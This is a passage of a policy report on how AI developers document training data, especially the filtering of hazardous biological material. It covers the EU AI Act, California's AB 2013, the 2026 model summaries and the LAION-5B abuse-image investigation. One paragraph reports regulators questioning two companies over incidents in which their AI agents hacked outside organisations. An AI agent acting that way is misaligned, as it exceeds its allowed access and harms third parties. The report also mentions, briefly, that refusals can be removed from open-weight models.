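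A signatory that uses such a filter has to tell the AI Office about it. Before a model goes on the market, the provider prepares a Safety and Security Model Report, which must include:

- a high-level description of the training method and data;
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail;
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
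- a description of every safety mitigation, how it meets the chapter's standard and what its limitations are.

Company B, the imaginary developer that removes every paper it can find on making viruses more transmissible, could leave its filter out of the public summary, and arguably out of the documentation form as well. But if it signed the safety chapter, had a model with systemic risk and used the filter as a safeguard, it would have to describe the filter and its limitations in the Model Report. One limitation might be that the filter never ran on synthetic data. The report must cover all safety mitigations, so if Company A's report doesn't mention a biology filter, the AI Office can infer that Company A doesn't rely on one. A blank optional box in the public summary wouldn't support that inference.

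The amount of evidence that must accompany the description depends on how much the provider relies on the filter. Signatories have to test their safeguards in proportion to that reliance, including under attack, and consider how far the safeguards "work as planned". Because this requirement is part of the rules on testing models, a provider could probably meet it by showing that its filtered model fails weapons-related tasks even after fine-tuning, though one could also read it as calling for an estimate of the filter's recall. Tests of the model are arguably more useful than a count of leftover documents, since the model's abilities are what matter in the end. But they don't show how much hazardous material the model was trained on, so they don't support a claim about quantity.

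The EU's public summary and documentation form allow a provider to claim that it excluded lawful but hazardous material from its training data. The safety chapter requires a signatory that relies on such filtering to disclose it to a regulator. But filtering is only one of several options in the chapter, and a provider can instead rely on refusals, output monitoring and restricted access. A company that already relies mainly on these other measures, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, has little reason to claim that its training data was free of hazardous material.

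The code is also voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose its own way to comply, and what it documents might not resemble a Model Report.

The provider should send the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions except those that national security laws require. If the office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must contain the justification for release but need not fully describe the safeguards, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the office learns how its data was filtered. The provider must update the report if something materially undermines its justification. A provider that relies on its filter would presumably have to do so if it discovered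 that a large unfiltered dataset had been used in training by mistake.

Signatories publish a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercially sensitive information. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to read the fullest exclusion claim a provider makes under EU law.

The threshold leaves out some large models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 22 trillion tokens would take about 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. If its developer released it under an open-source licence, and the Commission did not designate it as posing systemic risk anyway, the developer would not have to produce a Model Report or the confidential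 file. The Act would require only one document about the model's training data, the public summary.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems and services to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It applies to any developer that makes a system or service available to Californians, whether or not it charges for it, and has no compute threshold or open-source exemption. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* page, the deadline for systems released since the start of 2022 was 1 January 2026, and developers must post again before each new release or substantial modification. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs, so a start-up that adapts someone else's open model may need to post its own notice.

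Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a federal court's description of the notice as a high-level summary addressing "twelve enumerated topics". Grouped together, the topics in the bill, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) page reproduces, are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
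- the number of data points, which can be a general range, and their types;
- whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose;
- when the data was collected, and when the developer first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

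FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* page lists three exemptions to the law. They cover systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes that only a federal entity can use. The law would thus not require a notice for a model built for a government weapons laboratory, but it would for a general assistant sold to the public.

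None of the twelve topics mentions hazardous content. The closest is the one on cleaning, which is broader than Section 3.2 of the EU's public summary because it covers any cleaning, whatever its target. Company B modified its data by removing the virology papers, so it should say that it cleaned the data and why. As written, California's law therefore requires a public statement about a biology filter, while the EU leaves that statement optional.

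The law calls for a high-level summary, so the statement could contain very little detail. "We filter our datasets to improve quality and safety" would probably satisfy it, but a reader couldn't tell from that sentence whether the developer had removed weapons material, pornography or badly formatted web pages. A developer also doesn't have to say which datasets it cleaned, how well the cleaning worked or how much of its data is synthetic. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

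*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, reports that several leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were already working to comply with AB 2013. The main resistance came from xAI, which sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the last days of 2025. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that training datasets are valuable because they are secret.

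IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists xAI's claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case. It argued that the law was too vague and took its valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling left the law in force but did not settle whether it is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026).

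xAI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and told it that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Supporters of the law filed briefs in July. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies control what people can learn about these systems, and that transparency laws help users make informed decisions. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also sided with the state, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). At that point CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule before the end of the year.

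The trade-secret argument would be stronger against a law that required more detail. A competitor would struggle to copy xAI's data mix from a list of source types and a size range. But the names of data suppliers could be useful to a rival, and the statute requires developers to disclose sources or owners. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it got from others. For hazardous content, the outcome matters mainly because of the disclosure item on data cleaning. If xAI wins, developers could lose a legal reason to say anything public about filtering lawful material. A win for California would keep the requirement, but a statement as short as the sentence above would satisfy it.

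### The five instruments compared

A provider does not have to state in any of these documents how much hazardous material remains in the data, so it can meet all of its duties by making claims only about its process.

| Instrument | Who must write it | Who can read it | Where a biology filter might appear | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers of general-purpose models | Anyone | Optional box on data processing | August 2025 |
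| Data governance records, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities and, for some systems, an independent assessor | Nowhere obvious | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Technical documentation, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model see parts | Field on unsuitable sources, if the provider considers the material unsuitable | August 2025 |
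| Model Report, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office; the public may get a shortened version | Description of all safety mitigations | August 2025 |
| AB 2013 notice | Developers of generative AI available to Californians, with three exemptions | Anyone | Item on cleaning and its purpose | January 2026 |

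## What have developers disclosed so far?

The largest AI developers published no training-data summaries for at least seven months after EU law began requiring them. They then filed dozens around August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. The summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Apertus 1.5 do not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

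### How the summaries arrived

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from six prominent developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They searched the web, model repositories, legal pages and technical reports, and found none. A wider search turned up four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish open project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They also found a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 model that followed the template's structure, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as a public summary.

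Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements. They may have had some reason to be unsure, because Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission itself was still assessing how soon some newer models had to comply. But much smaller organisations had filled in the form.

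Critics suspected other motives. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from December 2025, suggests that the companies were delaying until enforcement began and waiting for a rival to publish the first full summary. It adds that they may have been reluctant to admit that they all pre-train on much the same public data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 Tech Policy Press article, reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries, although some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

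Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that now tracks the filings. The lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but for which it couldn't find one.

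The figure of 80 is fairly reliable, since anyone can open the documents. The figure of 46 is less certain, because the lab calls its analysis preliminary and some entries depend on whether one summary can cover several models. For example, the lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, but Google names that model in the summary for its Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it accepts that OpenAI might not owe a second one if Sol is built on Luna. The true number could also be higher, since the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba appear on neither list. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but it has since found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

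Providers must publish their summaries by the day of a model's release, but some came late. Google dated the first version of its Gemini 3 Pro summary 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model reached the EU market. Anthropic dated its Claude Opus 5 summary the day of the model's release, and OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra summary the day before that model's release.

### The AI Office's first questions

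The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expects providers to have worked out whether the rules apply to them, drafted their documentation, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their safety duties under Article 55.

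Some of the office's questions concern security more than data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office wrote to both companies about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

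The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says that the AI Office is also investigating compliance with the summary requirement. The investigation could establish whether a provider filled in the form properly, but the office doesn't plan to check whether a provider used particular content. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that rightsholders who suspect a company used their work must prove it in the national courts. A biosecurity researcher who suspects that a company trained on a dangerous protocol generally has no rights of their own to enforce there. Evidence of such training is more likely to come from an employee, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel.

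### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-6 Astra names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify which version. Common Crawl releases its archive in dated instalments, so an outsider looking for a particular virology paper wouldn't know which instalments to search. OpenAI describes its other public datasets in general terms, including "scientific and technical content".

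The template asks for the names of the top 10% of crawled domains. OpenAI gives only categories, such as academic, research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, and document-sharing services, so readers can't tell which research repositories it crawled. OpenAI also added a third box, "Other", to a yes-or-no question about licensing deals, and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. It doesn't specify whether it has the archive of any scientific publisher.

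OpenAI mentions filtering or exclusion in several places. The table shows how strong an exclusion claim each statement makes.

| OpenAI's statement | Data concerned | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The text was "curated and filtered for quality and safety" (with similar wording for images, audio and video) | The whole training mixture | Process |
| Datasets undergo "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training" | Public datasets other than Common Crawl | Process |
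| Crawled sources "were filtered for quality and safety before training" | OpenAI's own crawl | Process |
| OpenAI uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" | Training data, stated under public datasets and user data | Process, with no figure for the reduction |
| OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy sites as a signal for excluding domains | Public web datasets and OpenAI's own crawl | Process, with a named criterion |
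| OpenAI applies measures "intended to avoid or remove illegal content under Union law" | Training data in general | Process |
| These measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers | Training data in general | Weaker than a process claim |

OpenAI makes no claims about quantity or absence. The last statement doesn't commit OpenAI to a particular measure, since it would still be true if the company had used only keyword rules.

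The statement about piracy is the easiest to check because it refers to a public list. An auditor with access to the data could look for the listed domains and ask about any that remained. An equivalent statement about hazardous biology would list the topics OpenAI tried to remove and what it used to find them. "Safety" is much harder to check because OpenAI doesn't define it. The word could refer to pornography, hate speech, weapons or all three. OpenAI could have explained this in Section 3.3, the optional box on data processing, but it entered "N/A".

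A biosecurity researcher may learn more from OpenAI's statement that it did not design its crawler to get around paywalls or reach password-protected pages. If the crawler works as described, it should miss the full text of many subscription journals. It could still collect open-access papers and preprints, and a partner could supply the subscription articles.

### The same fields in four other summaries

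Three of the other summaries cover commercial models: Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI, formerly xAI. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a model whose weights and training data are meant to be open.

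| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None | None | 18, with links |
| Crawled domains | Categories | Categories, plus endings such as .com and .org | Broad sectors | Categories, with X as an example | No list |
| Measures against illegal content | "May include" filters, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | "May involve" filtering pornographic or violent content and child sexual abuse material | Filters, keyword rules and classifiers | A classifier that removes toxic text |
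| Optional box (Section 3.3) | "N/A" | "Not applicable" | Blank | Blank | A method to limit memorisation |
| Mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material | No | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic answers the question about illegal content in one sentence. It states that it took measures, without hedging with "may", but doesn't say what the scoring measured or which data the scoring covered.

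Google's answer is more hedged. Its examples of filtered material include pornographic and violent content, much of which is lawful, so Google has used the field on illegal content to mention filtering beyond what the field requires. The list doesn't mention weapons, though adding them would have taken only a few words. Google also refers to "safety filtering" in line with its commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly, and links to a general page about that commitment.

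xAI published its summary in July and SpacexAI replaced it in August, when it released Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) left the field on smaller public datasets blank. The August version fills it, partly with a sentence saying that the datasets undergo "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". OpenAI uses exactly those words for GPT-6 Astra. The two companies also describe their synthetic data and the languages in their training data in nearly identical terms.

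One company may have copied the other's filings, or both may have used the same outside adviser. Either way, a reader can't learn from the shared sentence how the two companies' filtering differs. When the template came out, Warso predicted that general descriptions would lead to boilerplate, and these two rivals have used the same boilerplate. The new Grok summary is longer than the old one but in one respect less informative, because SpacexAI refers only to "educational repositories", whereas xAI had listed academic and research repositories among its most relevant domains.

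The Swiss institute provides far more detail. It reports 17 trillion tokens of text, where the commercial developers tick "more than 10 trillion". It also names 18 large public datasets, with links, and points to a complete list of its pre-training datasets. One of the 18 is a collection of educational, scientific and technical PDFs, which a biosecurity researcher could download and search for dangerous papers. The institute has published the code it used to prepare the text for the first Apertus model and promises the equivalent for version 1.5, so the researcher could eventually work out which papers remained after filtering.

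Even so, this summary has gaps. The institute ticks "yes" to using crawlers and synthetic data, then omits the follow-up questions on both. Its filter also targets toxic text rather than weapons information. The statement "we remove toxic documents from the pretraining corpora" could be read as an absence claim, but the institute goes on to describe a classifier, which makes it a process claim. Toxicity classifiers generally look for abusive or hateful language, so a calmly written protocol for growing a pathogen would probably get through.

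The institute is the only one of the five developers to use the optional box, where it describes a technique called Goldfish loss. The training software skips about one token in 50 when it adjusts the model, so that the model can't learn long passages word for word. This helps with copyright, but a model can still learn how a protocol works without memorising its exact wording.

### Why the commercial summaries are so vague

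The AI Accountability Lab complained in August that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. It had trouble finding many of the documents, several of which were on pages unrelated to the model. Mistral didn't identify its crawlers, so website owners can't block them. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. The lab particularly objects to words like "may" and "some", which leave readers unsure whether a company took a given measure for a given model.

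One of the lab's complaints seems partly wrong. The lab wrote that xAI's summary for Grok mentions neither the removal of child sexual abuse material nor any other relevant measures. xAI's July text for Grok 4.5 doesn't name that material, but it lists filtering, keyword rules and classifiers.

Companies have reasons to stay vague. One is trade secrecy, which xAI invoked in its California lawsuit and the Commission partly accepts. The Law Society of Ireland also raises the possibility that disclosing sources in Europe could expose companies to legal claims elsewhere. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a list of crawled domains would be useful evidence in such a case. Blankvoort and colleagues also found that some of the template's fields are unclear.

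These reasons excuse some omissions better than others. The template explicitly asks for domain names, so a company that provides categories instead has chosen not to answer. On filtering, the template asks only for a general description of measures against illegal content, so most of what the companies wrote is probably acceptable. Even a stricter reading of the current template wouldn't require them to mention biology.

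### What the grades measure

The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues divide the template into 242 questions ("metrics"). One evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second evaluator then reviews the results with the first. They recorded no disagreements on the first five documents. This is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than agreement between two people scoring separately, because the second evaluator starts from the first one's answers.

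Each question carries a weight from 1 to 25. Four questions about the list of crawled domains carry the heaviest weights, which helps explain why commercial developers score badly. Questions that don't apply to a model are not counted. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension. The minimum score is 95% for an A+, 60% for a C+ and 40% for a D+, and a score below 25% is an F.

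| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The Phi-4 file deserved its low grades. One of Microsoft's answers about its use of data was that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. High grades are harder to interpret because they reflect the developer's circumstances as well as its candour. Bria 3.2 scored 95% for usefulness in the first assessment, but few of the template's detailed questions applied to it. Bria AI says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

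The evaluators have no access to the commercial developers' data, so they can judge only the document. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, they assume an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. In the Lab's assessment of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI scored 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness overall, but 100% for correctness in the section on data processing, which includes the removal of illegal content. That 100% means the evaluators found no contradiction in the text, and the score would have been the same if OpenAI's filter had failed to run on half of the data.

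The grades also give developers almost no reason to disclose a biology filter. The natural place to describe one is the optional box, which the lab grades on three questions with a weight of 1 each. One is whether the information is relevant to people's rights under EU law, so a weapons filter might not earn even those three points. A developer that described the filter under illegal content instead could lose marks, because there the evaluators check that the answer leaves out data selection practices. The lab is following the Commission's template here, so the change should be made to the template. Neither an A+ nor a D+ is a sign of how carefully a developer dealt with hazardous material.

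### Claims about weapons in other documents

Developers sometimes say more about hazardous material in model cards and system cards, documents they publish alongside a model to describe its training, testing and risks. The law doesn't prescribe a form for these cards, so a company can discuss whatever it thinks is relevant.

OpenAI mentions filtering the pre-training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge in the document accompanying gpt-oss, its downloadable model from 2025. It doesn't give the filter's threshold, its recall or the number of documents removed, and this claim about its process doesn't cover data added after pre-training. But readers can tell what kind of material OpenAI was looking for and at what stage, which they can't learn from its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

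The AI Accountability Lab lists gpt-oss among the 46 models without a summary. If the lab is right, OpenAI never published the summary that the law required for gpt-oss, and it made its claim about biology in a voluntary document. OpenAI did publish the required summary for GPT-6 Astra, but that summary doesn't mention biology, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI used a similar filter on the newer model.

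Users can remove the refusals from a downloadable model like gpt-oss, so OpenAI had a stronger reason to mention the filter than a company that keeps its weights private would have.

In 2025, a year before Claude Opus 5 came out, Chen and colleagues published Anthropic's work on filtering weapons material out of training data. Anthropic doesn't say in the Opus 5 summary whether it used that filter, or a similar one, on the model's data. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relies on safeguards and restricted access for those models. Even if it also filtered their training data, it doesn't claim that filtering left them unable to help with weapons.

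Google refers readers of its Gemini 3 Pro summary to separate model cards for details of each model in the family. Someone looking for a statement about weapons data would therefore have to read several documents and check whether a statement about one model applies to the others.

Developers generally write more about their evaluations than about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that training data was among the topics they were most opaque about. The companies tended to run many evaluations of their main models, but often gave outsiders limited information about the methods.

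In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI is frank about the limits of its evidence on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as intended. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to say that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The equivalent caution about filtering would be that removing every document a classifier flags doesn't show that no hazardous ones remain. OpenAI doesn't include this caution in its public summary, but it also makes no claim there about what remains.

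## What do datasheets add, and what have inspections of documented datasets found?

A datasheet describes a single dataset, whereas public summaries and system cards describe the training of a finished model. The dataset's makers write it voluntarily, usually when they release the data. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A large public dataset linked from an EU public summary might have a datasheet, which could give much more information about the data than the summary does.

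### The questions in a datasheet

Gebru and colleagues arrange their questions by the stages of a dataset's life:

- motivation: why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it;
- composition: what the dataset contains, including errors, confidential material and personal information;
- collection: how the creators got the data, over what period, and whether the people concerned consented;
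- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data;
- uses: what people have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it;
- distribution: who can have it, and under what licence or legal restrictions;
- maintenance: who looks after it, corrects it and answers questions about it.

The dataset's creators answer the questions. They should read most of the questions before collecting any data, because the process is partly meant to make them think about what they are doing. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers. They reworded their draft to discourage yes-or-no replies and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

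None of the datasheet's questions is about material that could help someone build a weapon. Several are on related subjects, but a dataset's creator could answer them honestly without mentioning such material.

| Question (paraphrased) | Why hazardous content might not come up |
|---|---|
| Would any of the data, viewed directly, offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety? | A calmly written protocol for growing a pathogen does none of these to most readers |
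| Could the dataset's contents or cleaning lead to harm in future uses? | The examples given are unfair treatment, legal risks and financial harms |
| Are there tasks for which people should not use the dataset? | The creators can rule out a use without describing the data |
| Do export controls or other regulatory restrictions apply? | Export controls cover some weapons technology but generally exempt published information |
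| Did the creators clean the data, for instance by removing items? | They can mention a removal without giving its target or size |

A careful creator would most naturally discuss dangerous biology under the datasheet question about future harm. Adding a dedicated question would be easy. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes extending datasheets to cover dataset security and concludes that a few extra questions would be enough.

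Several other documentation formats resemble datasheets, but none was designed with weapons in mind. Data statements, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman for language datasets, focus on whose language the data represents. The Dataset Nutrition Label, modelled on food labels, is a shorter standard overview that uses some of the datasheet questions. Google's data cards are a lightweight version of a datasheet.

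### Documenting data that nobody has read

The format suits a dataset whose makers know it well. Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on a collection of 2,000 film reviews, which one person could read in a few weeks. Even so, they had to answer several questions by saying they didn't know, because other researchers had built the collection and left incomplete records. They also reported that it had gone through "additional unspecified automatic filtering". They answered the question about offensive content by saying that some reviews might contain moderately inappropriate language, but that they didn't expect this to be the norm.

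*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), which adapts the format for machine translation, drops or simplifies many questions because an expert who documents someone else's dataset will rarely know how its makers collected or processed it.

The makers of a web-crawled dataset are in much the same position as that expert. They know which software they ran, but millions of strangers wrote the pages. They can count the documents and list the websites, but to describe the contents they have to extrapolate from a sample, trust a classifier or guess.

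### LAION-5B and its datasheet

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released the image dataset LAION-5B in 2022. Each of its 5.85 billion entries pairs a link to an online image with the caption from the web page. Viewing each image for one second would take 185 years. The accompanying paper, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), includes a datasheet with answers to 59 questions.

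LAION started with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption matches an image, to discard the roughly 90% with the weakest match. It also used CLIP to filter out illegal images. It kept images that were merely offensive so that safety researchers could study them, and attached automated labels. One classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be pornographic or sexualised, and flagged about 3% of the dataset. Another, Q16, looked for a wider range of disturbing content and is named after the sixteenth datasheet question, which asks about offensive material. Gebru and colleagues had wanted people to reflect on that question, but LAION used a classifier to answer it.

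Many of the answers are candid. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, that the safety labels are imperfect, and that the data's age is uncertain. They warn against using the dataset as it stands for production models. The warning did not rule out using selected subsets, and developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on several of them.

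Other answers have too little detail to be much use. The datasheet states that LAION removed certain images for safety, but not how many. It also states, correctly, that near-duplicates exist, but gives no indication of how many. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 700 million duplicate images, or about one entry in eight.

### What the Stanford investigation found

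The datasheet doesn't mention child sexual abuse material, but LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

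The full investigation began after Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, was reading captions and noticed one in Spanish that seemed to describe child exploitation. He alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet. Thiel started work that September, according to Fortune (2023).

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods:

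- Perceptual hashing, using Microsoft's PhotoDNA, turns an image into a fingerprint that barely changes if someone resizes the picture. Thiel compared these fingerprints with those of known abuse images.
- Cryptographic hashing does the same for identical copies of a file.
- Nearest-neighbour searches found images that resembled the confirmed matches and might be new cases.
- Classifiers helped to pick out further candidates.

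The researchers did not view the abuse images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the US clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them.

The validated images made up about one in 5.8 million entries. Experts checking images at random would have needed to view about 17 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Thiel could find them because child protection organisations had spent years compiling lists of known images. There is no comparable public list of hazardous documents, so an investigator looking for dangerous biology in a text dataset would have to decide what counts as dangerous and then search for it. Even if a trusted body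 kept fingerprints of the worst documents, someone could evade exact matching by paraphrasing or translating the text.

LAION (2024) reports that its own classifier had given the overwhelming majority of the identified abuse images very high scores, above 0.99. This may partly reflect where Thiel looked, since he began with links the classifier had flagged, but LAION later checked the whole dataset against lists of known images. The classifier had flagged about 176 million images, nearly all of them lawful, and LAION's policy was to label such images and leave them in. The filter meant to remove illegal images had missed the abuse images. The published labels could therefore help locate the material, but someone still had to investigate.

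### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, as the findings reached the press. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) said it had developed "rigorous filters" to detect and remove illegal content before release. This claim described LAION's process, and the filters did exist, but at least a thousand illegal images still got through.

Withdrawing the dataset couldn't undo the release, because other people already had copies and developers had trained models on the data. Thiel had scanned only LAION-5B, so other public datasets could contain similar material.

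LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, plus more from Thiel. LAION compared these with hashes it already held for its dataset and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It also removed millions of images that scored highly on its classifier, and offered a stricter version that excludes most pornography.

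LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but it bounds only the material that the partner organisations knew about in July 2024 and that the hashes could match. An abuse image nobody had reported would not be on the lists, and many of the hashes would miss a known image that someone had resized. The total could therefore be larger, and LAION goes too far when it treats the result as refuting higher estimates.

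LAION's main claim about the new dataset is more careful. It claims that the dataset contains no links to suspected abuse material known to those organisations as of July 2024. Because this claim is limited to named lists and a date, anyone with lawful access to the lists could check it. LAION also concedes that current filters alone are "not reliable enough" to guarantee that a web-scale dataset is free of such material.

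LAION also gave people a way to clean their old copies. A public list of the 2,236 links would have been a guide to illegal images, so LAION let people compare the old dataset with the new one and delete everything that was missing. This doesn't reveal which links were dangerous, because tens of millions of harmless ones were removed with them. A developer that removed weapons-related papers from a public dataset could disguise its removals in the same way, but would lose some useful data.

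LAION argues that the episode vindicates open data, because outsiders found the problem and helped fix it. Such a problem would be hard to find in a private dataset, which outsiders can't search. But openness also exposed LAION to a scandal that a company with equally bad private data would have avoided, which gives other developers a reason to keep their data closed.

### What the C4 audit found

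Inspections of text datasets have also turned up surprises. Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and used it to train the language model T5. They published scripts for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made a copy available for download, built a search index and examined its contents.

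The cleaned English version of C4 had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Its largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in languages other than English, so many of those were probably machine-translated. The corpus also had about 34 million tokens from US military websites, and scientific publishers were among its 25 largest sources. Dodge and colleagues weren't looking for weapons information, but a biosecurity researcher would want to check the patents, military pages and scientific papers, and might not have thought to if they knew only that C4 was "clean" web text.

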